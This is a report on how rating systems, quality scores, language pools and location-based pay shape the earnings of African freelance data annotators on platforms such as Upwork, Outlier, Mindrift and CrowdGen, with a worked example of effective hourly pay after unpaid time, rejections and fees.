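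High scores also lead to badges. Upwork has four: Rising Talent, Top Rated, Top Rated Plus and Expert-Vetted, which it reserves for the top 1% of freelancers. Freelancers who don't have a score yet can qualify for Rising Talent. Top Rated requires a current score of at least 90%, generally a score that high in 13 of the past 16 weeks, and earnings of at least $1,000 over 12 months. Top Rated freelancers get a badge on their profile and proposals, emails listing suitable jobs and faster payment on hourly contracts. The earnings requirement is hard to meet through very small jobs. An annotator who took only jobs like the $5 request for help with Outlier tasks would need 200 of them in a year.

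Freelancers can see which of their contracts raised or lowered the score, but Upwork doesn't tell them enough to calculate it themselves. It doesn't explain how many stars make an outcome successful or negative, or exactly how much extra weight a better-paid job carries. It shows only the current score, so freelancers who want to track changes have to keep their own record. A score can also fall without new feedback, because an old contract has dropped out of the calculation.

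Upwork's documentation on its Job Success Score is inconsistent. *What factors affect my Job Success Score* lists a lack of long-term contracts as a negative factor, but the main guide to the score states that this doesn't count against freelancers. Both could be true in a sense, because a freelancer without long-term contracts loses no points but has fewer successes to offset a bad outcome. The guide to reading one's own results also still mentions private feedback, which Upwork no longer collects.

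### The effect of ratings on earnings

When Upwork announced that it would display job-success scores in place of average star ratings, it argued that the scores helped the best freelancers win more contracts. It said this gave clients better experiences and brought them back with more work for everyone. Upwork also tells freelancers that strong reviews justify higher rates.

*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais 2014) reports an experiment with data-entry workers on oDesk, a marketplace that later merged with a competitor to form Upwork. Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers and gave each a public evaluation, detailed for some and coarse for others. The random selection matters because good workers would probably earn more even if nobody rated them, so comparing freelancers with high and low ratings can't show whether the ratings themselves affect earnings. Being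 hired substantially improved workers' later outcomes, as did receiving a more detailed evaluation.

The second result, which compares workers with detailed evaluations to those with coarse ones, is the better evidence on ratings. All of these workers had been hired, so the difference between them came from what later clients could read. The effect of getting a first job is harder to attribute to ratings, because the job also gives a worker practice and an entry in their work history, and either could help them find the next one.

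Pallais argues that newcomers have trouble getting hired because clients pay for information that benefits somebody else. Suppose a client expects a beginner's work to be worth $18 and the job costs $20. The client would lose $2 by hiring the beginner, while a good review might bring the beginner $50 in later work. Hiring would leave the two of them better off overall, but the client has no reason to do it unless the beginner can make up the $2. Newcomers can bid low, but Upwork's *What is feedback building* prohibits offering free work to earn a good review, and freelancers who do so risk suspension. The rule stops people from buying reputations with sham jobs, but it also prevents honest beginners from working for free to get started.

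#### Applicants from poorer countries

A verified record may matter even more to applicants from poorer countries. Agrawal, Lacetera and Lyons (2016), in *Does standardized information in online markets disproportionately benefit job applicants*, examined hiring by employers in developed countries on an online platform for contract labour. These employers were less likely to hire workers from less developed countries, even after the researchers controlled for many other differences between applicants. Workers with a verified history on the platform were more likely to be hired, and this advantage was larger for those from less developed countries. Workers from these countries also had a larger advantage in the wages they asked for and in their chances of being shortlisted or interviewed.

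One likely reason is that clients know less about a foreign worker's background. An employer in Chicago may not know how to judge a degree from a university in Kisumu, but can easily compare two freelancers' records on the same website. If this is the reason, ratings can reduce the disadvantage of coming from a poorer country, but only for freelancers who already have ratings, which excludes Africans who never win a first contract.

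This study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than Pallais's because the researchers did not randomly assign work histories. Workers who had built one may also have written better proposals or chosen their jobs more carefully. These hidden differences would make the result misleading only if they mattered more among workers from poorer countries than among others, which is possible but less obvious.

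#### Rating inflation

Ratings also become less informative when nearly everyone gets the top mark. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large online labour market where the average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts rated five stars rose from 33% to 85%. Between 2014 and 2016, only about 9% of contracts received four stars or fewer, so even a four-star rating could put a freelancer near the bottom.

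The researchers wanted to know whether freelancers had improved or clients had become more generous. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict star ratings from written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments did become more positive, but the star ratings rose much faster. By this measure, more than half the increase in ratings was inflation. Clients who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

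For ten months, the marketplace also asked clients for a second, private rating that it showed to nobody. Private ratings fell, while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the clients who said privately that they would definitely not hire the person again, 28.4% gave four stars or more in public. The marketplace then began publishing averages of the private ratings, grouped so that freelancers couldn't tell which client had given which. The private ratings immediately started to rise, although the written comments changed little. Since anonymous clients had no retaliation to fear, Filippas and colleagues conclude that many didn't want to damage a freelancer's prospects.

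Upwork's decision to drop private ratings is therefore a trade-off. Freelancers can now see the kind of feedback that lowers their score, and clients can no longer praise them publicly while lowering their score privately. But clients who would have criticised them privately may now give five stars or no rating, which makes the score less useful for telling freelancers apart. If clients stop trusting high ratings, they may judge freelancers by cruder signs such as nationality, although neither study tested this.

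None of this research isolates African annotators. Pallais's workers did data entry, which is close to annotation, but the experiment wasn't about Africa. Agrawal and colleagues grouped workers from all less developed countries together. Kim, Asante-Agyei and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the Meaning of Success on Digital Labor Platforms*, followed 108 Upwork freelancers between 2019 and 2023, but 87% were in the United States, and participants had to have earned at least $1,000 before joining. Their median rate was $41 an hour. *Bad Client Feedback on Digital Labor Platforms* (2024) also points out that researchers have studied the harm of bad reviews less than the benefits of good ones. Ratings probably matter to a Kenyan annotator on Upwork, but these studies can't show how many dollars a good one is worth.

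### Quality scores on annotation platforms

Unlike Upwork's clients, annotation platforms receive thousands of small answers from people they have never met, and checking every one by hand would cost too much. They usually plant test items, compare workers with each other and have reviewers grade a sample.

A test item is a task whose answer the platform already knows. The platform mixes these items in with ordinary tasks so that workers can't tell which are tests, and uses the share they get right to estimate their accuracy. Suppose it gives each worker 20 yes-or-no test items and requires 17 correct answers, or 85%. Someone clicking at random would pass only about once in 800 attempts, but a careful worker who is right 90% of the time would still fail about 13% of the time by chance. With 200 test items and the same requirement, the careful worker's risk of failing falls to around 1%. As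 with the Job Success Score, measurement errors mostly affect people with short records.

A platform can score workers without knowing the correct answers by comparing them with each other. It gives the same item to several people, takes the majority's answer as correct and lowers the score of anyone who disagrees. If three workers each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. A group can therefore be more accurate than its typical member, and the method costs much less than hiring an expert.

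Reviewers are more useful for longer work, such as a transcript or a written explanation of why one chatbot answer is better than another. The grade depends on the reviewer's knowledge and on how clearly the guidelines define a good answer.

A platform can use these scores to decide what work to offer someone. Workers above a certain level might see harder and better-paid tasks or become reviewers, while those below it might go back to training or see no tasks. Mindrift pays only for tasks completed accurately, according to the Pulitzer Center investigation, so poor work there can leave a worker unpaid for those tasks and without access to later projects.

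#### When the minority is right

Majority voting can fail when one worker knows something the others don't. Suppose a platform asks three Kenyans whether a comment in Sheng is insulting. One recognises a new slang word and correctly answers yes. The other two don't know the word, and each has a 40% chance of answering correctly. In 36% of such cases both will be wrong, and the platform will mark the correct worker's answer as an error. If she answered only questions like this, her score would be about 64% even though she never made a mistake.

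The problem is likely to be greatest where developers most need local knowledge, of slang, regional spellings or political insults, for example. The other methods don't avoid it entirely, since a test item can have a wrong official answer and a reviewer from Mombasa may correct a word that is normal in western Kenya. Platforms can discard items that divide workers, ask a specialist to settle them or let workers contest a grade, but each option costs money or slows delivery.

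*How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (AlgorithmWatch, 2026) describes the experience of Aman, a content moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region. During the war there, he had to make quick either-or decisions about posts from his own region in which hate speech was hard to distinguish from news. He said this ambiguous material affected moderators' competency ratings and bonuses. His account shows how workers can lose pay when difficult decisions are scored as if they were easy. However, Aman was not a freelance annotator, and his account doesn't describe how the firm arrived at the "right" answer.

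#### Scores at outsourcing firms

AlgorithmWatch collected testimonies from workers at outsourcing firms in Kenya through direct contact and a confidential survey shared in Telegram and WhatsApp groups. The firms typically scored workers on tasks completed per hour, accuracy, error rates, decision speed, idle time, attendance and problems found in quality checks. Managers used the results to decide shifts, bonuses, contract renewals and discipline. One worker, Lawrence, said he had to process more tasks per hour while meeting a higher accuracy target, even when the material was disturbing.

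Workers also described being "on the bench", when the firm suspended them without pay but expected them to remain available. Lilian, a former moderator, was benched for months at a time and struggled to pay for rent and food. Another, Vivian, was benched and never called back. For workers in this position, a contract with an outsourcing firm offers little more security than a freelancer has when no tasks are available.

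The survey shows that these practices exist but not how common they are, because AlgorithmWatch doesn't report how many people answered or what share had each experience. People who had suffered under them may also have been more likely to reply. The comparison with freelancers is limited too, because an outsourcing firm can discipline someone for being idle between tasks, whereas an annotation platform that pays by the task has less reason to do so. Kinyua, who has worked both for Sama and on platforms including Toloka, nevertheless described similar pressure online: "You cannot afford not to hit the targets."

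### Monitoring

Scores measure finished work, but clients who pay by the hour also want to know whether a freelancer is working. On hourly contracts, Upwork's desktop app automatically takes screenshots and records activity levels. Upwork says this protects both sides, because the freelancer has a record of the hours and the client can see how they were used. On fixed-price jobs, the client deposits the money in advance, and Upwork releases it when the client approves the result.

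Monitoring may help freelancers who don't have a reputation yet. Agrawal and colleagues found that an online monitoring tool could substitute for a verified work history. A client who can watch the work has less need to know how the freelancer performed for others. A newcomer in Kampala might therefore have a better chance of getting an hourly job with screenshots than a fixed-price job where the client can see only a blank profile.

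In exchange, the freelancer gives up some privacy, including over anything else on the screen when the app takes a screenshot. Activity levels can also be a poor measure of annotation work. Someone listening closely to a long recording or comparing two chatbot answers may register less activity than someone clicking carelessly through images.

Upwork's description of the app mentions no webcam recording. Outlier tests applicants on video, but checking identity or skills before admission is different from filming people while they work. The evidence on African annotators doesn't show how often platforms film them at work.

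### Suspension and appeals

Upwork can stop a freelancer from sending proposals or taking new contracts if several clients leave negative feedback. Upwork's *Our approach to negative feedback* states that this affects fewer than 2% of the freelancers working on the site. Blocked freelancers can finish their existing contracts but have to wait six months before they can appeal. Upwork doesn't specify how many bad reviews lead to a block, or whether the share of freelancers blocked differs by country.

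Six months is a long wait for a freelancer who relies on Upwork for income, and it is hard to improve a poor record in the meantime without being able to win new jobs. Upwork says it blocks these freelancers because clients need to be able to trust the people they find on the site. The rule requires complaints from more than one client, so a single unfair review shouldn't trigger it.

Suspensions for breaking the rules follow a different procedure. Upwork shows freelancers whether their account is in good standing, at risk, at high risk or blocked, so some get a warning. Upwork says it typically emails suspended users the reason and reviews most appeals within two business days. A successful appeal has to show that Upwork made a mistake or provide important new information. Disagreeing with the decision is unlikely to be enough, and opening another account is against the rules. The fast review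 therefore mainly helps people who know what they are accused of and have evidence against it.

Blessing, the Nigerian worker who waited about four months for her first Mindrift task, got even less explanation. About six months after she joined, Mindrift blocked her account without notice. She contacted support several times and eventually learned that she had violated a rule. When she asked which one, she got no answer. She told Arends and Cleary that she had about $140 left in the account and never received it.

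The journalists' article gives no explanation from Mindrift for the block, so readers cannot tell whether Blessing had broken a rule. The company might have suspected her of sharing an account or hiding her location, or an automated check might have been wrong. It is also unclear whether Mindrift had already approved the work behind the $140. If it had, a later breach of the rules would not obviously justify keeping the money. Some of the Kenyans who lost their Remotasks accounts in March 2024 also had their earnings returned to the platform.

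Platforms have a reason to be vague about why they suspend accounts, because detailed explanations would help people who trade in accounts avoid detection. But a company can tell a worker which rule it believes she broke without revealing how it found out. If it doesn't, and the law doesn't entitle her to a reason, she can't identify or correct any mistake.

The large pools of approved workers also weaken platforms' incentive to investigate suspensions carefully. Kanyugi said platforms make clear to workers that many others are waiting and that anyone unhappy with the conditions can leave. If Mindrift closed Blessing's account by mistake, it could give her tasks to someone else the same day, while she lost the $140 and the months she had spent qualifying.

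## Language pools and pay by language and country

For language work, the platform first places each worker in a language pool, the group of people it admits to tasks in one language or regional variety. Ratings and quality scores then rank workers within that pool. The pool determines which tasks a worker sees and often how much those tasks pay, so two equally careful annotators can earn very different amounts for the same work.

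### How platforms sort speakers

Welo Data, the AI data business of the translation company Welocalize, recruits for many languages separately and often ties a pool to a country. *Shape the Future of AI* invites Zulu speakers who live in South Africa. Hausa speakers must live in Nigeria to join their language's pool, and Amharic speakers must live in Ethiopia. A Hausa speaker in Niger therefore can't join through these postings. Like Mindrift's talent pool, these pools are for future work, and Welo Data tells members the pay only when a suitable project appears.

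Some companies divide a language further. Your Personal AI's *Swahili (Tanzania) Language Annotator* role is only for native speakers from Tanzania, while Perle looks for Swahili transcribers who can follow a speaker switching into English or Sheng. Such switching is common. *GENDIS* found that 40% of the Kenyan YouTube comments it sampled mixed two or more languages and 9% contained Sheng.

Choosing annotators by nationality alone can leave some languages uncovered. The three Nigerian annotators for *GENDIS* reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba, but about 7% of the Nigerian comments contained Igbo. A client who needs Igbo therefore has good reason to ask for Igbo speakers rather than just Nigerians. The Nigerians also agreed with each other much less than the Kenyans did, scoring 0.47 against 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers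 mainly blame ambiguous comments such as "man must hustle", and three annotators are too few to show whether missing languages also lowered agreement.

Companies usually start by asking applicants how fluent they are. RWS's *AI Data Specialist*, an advertisement on a Kenyan job site, requires native-level Swahili and English at B2 or above, the fourth of six levels on the standard European scale. RWS sets the same conditions for Oromo speakers in Nairobi. Welo Data's *Data Trainer-Somali Speaker* also requires a bachelor's degree. The job is to look at an image and answer a question about it, such as what the title of a spreadsheet is. It isn't obvious why this takes a degree, and the requirement rules out many fluent speakers.

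Applicants then usually take a test. At Outlier, the result can affect their pay as well as their admission. Testing is harder in a language that is new to a platform, because the staff may not include anyone who can mark the answers. The company must then rely more on indirect evidence such as degrees, residence and work history. Perle asks for at least two years of professional experience from its Swahili transcribers, and sets the same minimum in *Expert Audio Transcriber, Afrikaans*.

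Suppose a woman in Nairobi speaks Somali, Swahili and English, and a platform admits her to its Somali pool for residents of Kenya. If one client orders English ratings from people in the United States and another orders Swahili ratings from Tanzanians, she could do both jobs but won't see either on her dashboard. In a week without Somali work, she sees no jobs, however busy the platform is. She could apply to a Swahili pool that accepts Kenyans, but that would probably mean another unpaid test.

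### Advertised rates for African languages

Outlier has recruited for at least one African language, Kiswahili. The work in *Kiswahili Freelance Writer* was to rank chatbot answers, write short stories and assess AI-generated text. Outlier's clearest published rates are for similar work in Asian languages, in *Fluent in Telugu?*, for residents of India, and *Fluent in Malay?*, for residents of Malaysia. These rates are maximums, and Outlier pays less for onboarding and for what it calls overtime phases. It also pays bonuses, which add 7.5% on average.

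Invisible, another company that hires freelancers to train chatbots, advertises wide pay ranges. The top rate is about eight times the bottom one in its *Xhosa Language Specialist* and *Zulu Language Specialist* listings, and nearly 11 times for Swahili. The company sets the exact rate after considering the applicant's experience, expertise and location, so the advertised range gives a Kenyan applicant little idea of what to expect.

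Appen recruits through a site called CrowdGen. CrowdGen's *Transcription Specialist [Somali]* and CrowdGen's *Transcription Specialist [Afrikaans]* offer nearly identical work correcting machine-made transcripts. CrowdGen's *Somali–English Translation Checking Project* paid by the sentence pair instead, at four cents each. CrowdGen estimated that a worker could check 120 pairs an hour, or one every 30 seconds, which would pay $4.80 an hour. Someone who took a minute over each pair would have earned $2.40 an hour.

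Welo Data hires for African and European languages on several projects. Its *Translator Validator-Swahili Speakers (Remote)* job involves comparing two machine translations and explaining which is better, and Welo Global's *Project Chiron* is the French version of the Somali image job. For English speakers in South Africa, Welo Data has advertised transcription, and its *Digital Content Evaluation Specialist* job covers films, music, podcasts and other entertainment. OpenTrain AI's *Kinyarwanda Language Expert* (2026) and the reposted advertisement *Amharic Language Specialist* list the highest rates for African languages.

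| Language | Work | Where applicants may live | Advertised rate per hour | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Labelling and comparing data | Listed in Kenya | $8 | 2026 | RWS |
| Swahili | Judging translations | Kenya, Tanzania | $3.75 | Undated | Welo Data |
| Swahili | Testing chatbots | Worldwide | $6–$65 | Undated | *Swahili Language Specialist* |
| Oromo | Labelling and comparing data | Nairobi | $8 | Undated | RWS |
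| Somali | Answering questions about images | No country given | $24 | Undated | *Data Trainer-Somali Speaker* |
| Somali | Correcting transcripts | Anywhere | $13 | Undated | CrowdGen |
| Somali | Checking translations | No country given | About $4.80 | Oct–Dec 2025 | CrowdGen |
| Afrikaans | Correcting transcripts | Anywhere | $5.50 | Undated | CrowdGen |
| Xhosa | Reviewing AI text | South Africa | $8–$65 | Undated | Invisible |
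| Zulu | Reviewing AI text | No country given | $8–$65 | Undated | *Zulu Language Specialist* |
| Kinyarwanda | Translating and reviewing | Worldwide | $40–$95 | June 2026 | OpenTrain AI |
| Amharic | Translating, dubbing and labelling | No country given | $40–$95 | Undated | *Amharic Language Specialist* |
| English | Transcribing | South Africa | $12.50 | Undated | Welo Data |
| English | Rating entertainment content | South Africa | About $5 | Undated | Welo Data |
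| French | Answering questions about images | Worldwide | $39.60 | Undated | Welo Global |
| Telugu | Rating and writing text | India | Up to $7.50 | 2026 | Outlier |
| Malay | Rating and writing text | Malaysia | Up to $11 | 2026 | Outlier |

Hausa and Yoruba are missing from the table, although each has tens of millions of speakers. Welo Data has pools for both languages but says it will give pay details only once there is a project.

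Some advertised figures are hard to trust. The Kinyarwanda and Amharic advertisements have the same range, so whoever wrote them may have copied a standard figure instead of pricing each language. Wing Data's *AI Trainer* advertisement is even less reliable, because it is titled for Swahili speakers in Kenya but lists Mandarin and Cantonese as the required languages. The company offers $5 to $18 an hour for recording and labelling audio and video, depending on language, expertise and location.

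### Separating language from country

Most of these advertisements differ in language, country and task, but a few allow a closer comparison. Welo's French and Somali image jobs have the same instructions, the same 10 hours a week and the same degree requirement, but French pays $39.60 an hour and Somali $24. Welo accepts French speakers worldwide and names no country for Somali speakers, so a graduate in Djibouti, where many people speak both, could apparently apply for either job. She would earn 65% more an hour in French, and the difference must come from the language because her country would be the same.

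A third version of Welo Global's *Project Chiron*, open only to residents of India, pays Hindi speakers $14.40 an hour. The lower rate could reflect the large number of educated Hindi speakers, local pay in India, or both.

CrowdGen's transcription jobs show a larger gap between languages. They pay $13 an hour for Somali and $5.50 for Afrikaans, and people can do both from anywhere. But the company may have based these rates on where speakers live. Most Afrikaans speakers live in South Africa and Namibia, whereas many Somali speakers have emigrated to North America and Europe, where $5.50 an hour would attract few of them. If the company set the Somali rate to attract emigrants, speakers in Somalia benefit from it too.

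Pay can also differ between tasks in the same language. Somali transcription on CrowdGen pays nearly three times as much as Somali translation checking did. The difficulty of the work and the client's budget and deadline could all contribute to the difference.

RWS appears to give country more weight. It offers $8 for both Swahili and Oromo, although far fewer people in Kenya speak Oromo, and it warns in the Oromo advertisement that people living elsewhere will get a different rate. RWS accepts Amharic applicants from around the world and sets their rate by location, but it doesn't give a figure. Two Amharic speakers could therefore join the same project from Nairobi and Johannesburg and receive different pay.

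The effect of country on pay is harder to isolate for English. In Welo Data's *English Language Speaker* (2026), people in the United States get $20.30 an hour to judge search results and recommended places. South Africans get about $5 to rate entertainment content for Welo, which is similar but not identical work. However, they get $12.50 for transcription and $13.75 in Welo Data's *English Audio Verifier*. Since Welo's rates differ this much between English tasks in South Africa, location probably doesn't explain the whole gap with the United States.

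*GENDIS* is the clearest example of pay differing by country, because all its annotators followed the same instructions and labelled the same number of comments. They received $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. They worked in different languages, but the project paid its institution's standard rates for short-term consultants, which depend on country and seniority.

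### Differences between platforms

The platform a worker uses can affect pay as much as language or country. *The AI Training Rate Card* for 4 December 2026, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, draws on 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For each kind of work, it compares the median advertised rate on the highest-paying platform with that on the lowest-paying one.

For roles open to US residents, the highest-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, the gap reached 12.5 times, from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. When the site included roles in all countries, the typical gap was 3.8 times. Restricting the comparison to one country should have narrowed the gap if differences between countries were the main cause. The two comparisons don't cover exactly the same kinds of work, but they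 suggest that advertised pay differs a great deal between platforms even when they recruit in the same country.

For roles in English, the medians ran from $12 an hour at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr. Jobs for lawyers and scientists may count as English roles along with basic labelling, and a platform that advertises mostly for specialists will have a high median whatever it pays other workers. Someone in Accra therefore wouldn't necessarily earn 13 times as much by switching platforms.

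AITraining.jobs is a commercial site that has referral links and sells interview practice for $9 to $39, so it benefits when the work looks attractive. The rate card counts advertisements, so one that leads to no work counts as much as one that leads to hundreds of hours. Most of the roles are also closed to people in much of the world, so the overall figures are a poor guide to what an African applicant can get.

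micro1's *Data Annotator* role has fewer restrictions, so it gives a better idea of pay. Listed on the same board in December 2026, it pays $6 to $10 an hour for labelling video and audio. The midpoint is $8, compared with a median of $30 for all annotation and labelling roles on the board. Residents of most countries can apply, including Kenya and Nigeria, but micro1 excludes five African countries south of the Sahara or bordering it, among them Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

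### Why platforms pay by location

Companies often justify location-based rates by comparing them with local pay. In CrowdGen's *Transcription Specialis [Zulu]* (2026), Appen promises pay "always above minimum wage in your market". Scale AI uses a similar standard for Outlier. A company with this policy can pay less in countries with a lower minimum wage.

CrowdGen makes the same promise to Afrikaans transcribers, but its advertised rate of $5.50 an hour is well below the minimum wage in Britain, where many South Africans live. If people can do the job from anywhere, CrowdGen must either pay transcribers in Britain more than that rate or break its promise.

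Other companies refer to living costs. Mindrift, for example, uses a cost-of-living index, which compares prices between places. If such an index put prices in Nairobi at 40% of those in New York, a platform that followed it strictly would pay $8 in Nairobi for a task that pays $20 in New York. Both workers could then afford roughly the same local food and housing, but the Nairobi worker would have to work 2.5 times as many hours to buy a laptop sold at the same dollar price in both cities. Welo pays more for French than for Somali in Djibouti, which a cost-of-living index can't explain because it would give the same result for everyone in the country.

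Competition for work is another explanation, though companies are less likely to mention it in an advertisement. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) cites International Labour Organization (ILO) research that attributes regional pay gaps partly to faster growth in the number of online workers in poorer countries. Where many people compete for each task, a platform can fill its projects at a low rate. The paper also notes that clients reserve some of the best-paid tasks for particular languages and countries, most often in North America. This can lower average earnings elsewhere even when a platform pays everyone the same for a given task, because workers in Africa are not offered those better-paid tasks.

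Clients sometimes need workers in a particular place. Welo has a practical reason to restrict its content-rating job to South Africa, because a South African is more likely than an American to notice that a South African film has the wrong description. But this doesn't explain why the job pays $5 an hour, since local knowledge could equally be a reason to pay more. Whether platforms should pay by location is part of the wider dispute over fair pay.

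### High rates in small pools

Workers in a rare language can be paid a higher rate and still earn less overall, because there may be very little work to share. In an invented example, a rare-language pool pays $8 an hour and has 500 hours of tasks a month. If 200 people share them equally, each works 2.5 hours and earns $20. A common-language pool pays $5 an hour but has 40,000 hours of tasks a month. If 1,000 people share them equally, each works 40 hours and earns $200.

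The rare-language workers earn 60% more an hour but only a tenth as much in total. To earn $200 from 2.5 hours, they would need a rate of $80 an hour. They could also earn $200 at their current rate if the platform admitted only 20 people, which would give each of them 25 hours of work. But a platform that practises labour hedging has little reason to keep its pool so small.

If all 200 people stayed in the pool but the 20 fastest took all the work, those 20 would earn $200 each and the other 180 would earn nothing. A survey of those who had worked that month would make pay in the pool look quite high, because it would leave out the people still waiting for work.

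Small pools are also cheap for clients. All the work in the rare language costs $4,000 a month in wages, compared with $200,000 in the common one. A client could double the rare-language rate for another $4,000 a month, which may be worthwhile if it has promised to support that language by a deadline. Rates for languages such as Somali and Kinyarwanda can therefore be high even when total demand is very low.

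The advertisements give some indication of hours but not of how many people share them. Welo's Somali trainers would earn $240 a week if they got the full 10 hours on offer. The Swahili translation job lasts only two weeks, so someone who worked 20 hours each week would earn $150 in total. Welo has three people judge every Swahili sample independently, which triples the paid work in each batch.

### Transcription and speech recording

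Transcribers often get paid per hour of audio, however long it takes to transcribe. *Swahili Audio Transcriber*, an advertisement for remote work based in Nairobi, offers $15 to $25 per hour of audio for interviews, podcasts and field recordings that mix standard Swahili with slang and regional dialects.

A common rule of thumb is that an hour of clear speech takes about four hours to transcribe. At that speed, the job would pay between $3.75 and $6.25 per hour of work. Background noise, several people talking at once or unfamiliar slang could easily double the time and halve the hourly pay. To earn the $8 an hour that RWS offers Swahili speakers, a transcriber would have to finish each hour of audio in less than two hours at the lower rate, or in just over three at the higher one.

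The rate for a European language can be far higher. CrowdGen's *Flemish Audio Transcriber* job offered $85 per valid hour of audio, at least 3.4 times the Swahili rate. If transcribing an hour of audio took four hours, that would be about $21 per hour of work. The two jobs also differ in country and company, so language may not explain the whole gap, and workers may not be paid for recordings that turn out to be invalid.

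Many transcribers now correct a machine's draft instead of typing everything themselves. In *Amharic Linguist*, the mobile research company GeoPoll recruits people to do this and pays per audio hour, at a rate that depends on the task and the person's experience. A good draft saves time and so raises the worker's hourly pay, but a bad one can take longer to fix than starting again. Speech recognition also tends to be weaker in languages with little training data. GeoPoll's workers bear the risk of a bad draft, whereas CrowdGen pays its Somali transcribers for the time they spend, so the company bears most of the risk if it accepts the hours they record.

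In the posting *Swahili Transcript Editor*, the rate applies to each minute of audio that the editor completes and the company approves. Applicants must be available for at least 60 minutes of audio a week, which would take about four hours by the same rule of thumb. Under another posting with the same title, freelancers have 12 hours to accept or decline a file and are not guaranteed a minimum number of files.

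Recording speech takes less skill than transcribing it, but the sessions can be very short. Wing Data advertises $5 to $18 an hour and pays in proportion to a task's length. Its tasks start at five minutes, and one that short pays between 42 cents and $1.50. Finding a quiet room and reading the instructions could take longer than the recording.

Publicly funded and community projects don't necessarily pay more than commercial ones. Some speech collections, such as Mozilla's Common Voice, rely largely on volunteers. Annotators for *GENDIS*, a text project led by World Bank researchers, each worked about 10 to 12 hours. If their daily rates were for eight hours, the Kenyans earned between $1.31 and $1.74 an hour and the Nigerians about $1.08. RWS, a commercial company, offers several times as much for Swahili and Oromo work in Kenya.

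## Unpaid time, deductions, long hours and harmful material

Effective hourly pay falls below the advertised rate because of rejected work, fees, costs and unpaid time. One formula combines these losses:

E = [r × p × (1 − q) × (1 − f) − c] / (p + u)

E is effective hourly pay, r the advertised rate, p the hours spent on tasks, q the share of work rejected, f the share of the remaining pay that goes in fees, c the worker's costs and u the unpaid hours.

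### A worked example

A hypothetical freelancer works at an advertised rate of $7 an hour. In one week she spends 20 hours on tasks and another 10 on searching for work, tests and training. Clients reject 15% of her work, a marketplace takes 10% of what they pay, and she spends $5 on internet data and electricity.

Twenty hours at $7 come to $140. Rejections reduce that to $119, fees to $107.10 and costs to $102.10. She has worked 30 hours, so she earns about $3.40 an hour, slightly less than half the advertised rate.

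Removing one loss at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change to the example | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|
| None | $3.40 |
| No unpaid hours | $5.11 |
| No rejected work | $4.03 |
| No fees | $3.80 |
| No data or power costs | $3.57 |

Unpaid time lowers her pay far more than any other factor. Halving it to five hours would raise her pay to $4.08, a bigger increase than she would get if clients never rejected her work. Rejections would lower her pay as much as unpaid time does only if clients rejected about a third of her work.

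The ranking changes for people with little work, because some costs stay the same however much they earn. If she had only 5 paid hours and 2.5 unpaid ones but spent the same $5 on data and power, those costs would come to 67 cents an hour instead of 17, and her effective pay would fall to $2.90 an hour. In a week with no tasks, she would lose money.

The example also combines losses from different routes. On an annotation platform, f may include only the cost of withdrawing money, because the platform takes its share before it shows the worker a rate.

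### Unpaid tests, training and searching

Measurements of unpaid time come mainly from worldwide surveys of online freelancers who do many kinds of work. Fairwork (2022), a research project that rates platforms on their working conditions, found that respondents averaged more than 8.5 hours a week on unpaid tasks such as looking for clients, applying for jobs, taking qualification tests and dealing with overly demanding clients. About 40% of respondents named searching for clients or tasks as their most common kind of unpaid work, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the survey, *New Fairwork study exposes the precarious working conditions of online work platforms*.

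Rani, a researcher at the ILO, gives a similar average of eight unpaid hours a week, or about 28% of total working time, and says the share is higher in developing countries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, who averaged 14.8 paid and 7.8 unpaid hours a week, an unpaid share of 34%. The imaginary freelancer, who spends a third of her working time unpaid, is therefore close to the average in that study, but none of these figures describes African annotators specifically.

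Self-employed people outside platforms usually allow for unpaid time in their prices. A plumber, for example, charges enough per job to cover the drive between customers. Rani argues that online freelancers find this difficult because they face so much competition. The freelancer in the example would have to double her rate, to about $14, to take home $7 for every hour she worked, and a client could easily find someone cheaper.

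AlgorithmWatch's journalists contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Most of the workers they quote live outside Africa. One of them, John, in Brighton, England, signed up with Outlier in December 2024 at $15 an hour. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so his pay averaged $11.25 an hour overall, before any other deductions. He spent two of the unpaid hours preparing for a project that never started.

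Other Outlier workers estimated their effective hourly pay after counting time spent on meetings, administration and training. One in Portugal estimated about $4, one in the United States less than $5 and one in Germany $7. These figures come from memory rather than time records, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to talk to the journalists. An African worker who did the same training at a lower advertised rate would earn proportionally less.

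Unpaid training lowers a worker's average hourly pay most when little paid work follows it. Four hours of training make up 9% of the worker's total time on a project that provides 40 paid hours, but half on one that provides only four. Workers can't know how much paid work will follow when they start training, because clients delay and cancel projects.

Tasks can also take longer than the platform allows. Outlier workers described an on-screen timer that stopped when they took a break, even to go to the toilet. If they needed more time, they could continue at a reduced rate or give up. On some projects, they earned nothing if they didn't finish within the extra time. A worker in North Carolina said all their work disappeared when the timer stopped. Hours lost this way count as u in the formula, although they were as demanding for the worker as any others.

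### Rejected and unfinished work

Rejection is a particular risk for people paid by the task. For *Serving Putin*, Arends (2024) interviewed five Africans who worked or had worked for Toloka. Felix, a Kenyan software engineer, had left a regular job for something more flexible and could make up to $7 an hour. Laura, in South Africa, said that each task paid less than a dollar and that Toloka paid nothing for rejected tasks, so a person could spend five hours on one and earn nothing. She made about $7 in two months alongside a full-time job and decided it wasn't worth the effort.

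Toloka told Arends that its rates are competitive and fair, and that it sets them using pay data from sources such as Glassdoor and LinkedIn. It also said that workers see the task and the fee before they begin and can stop at any time. But workers can't judge from the fee how likely their work is to be rejected.

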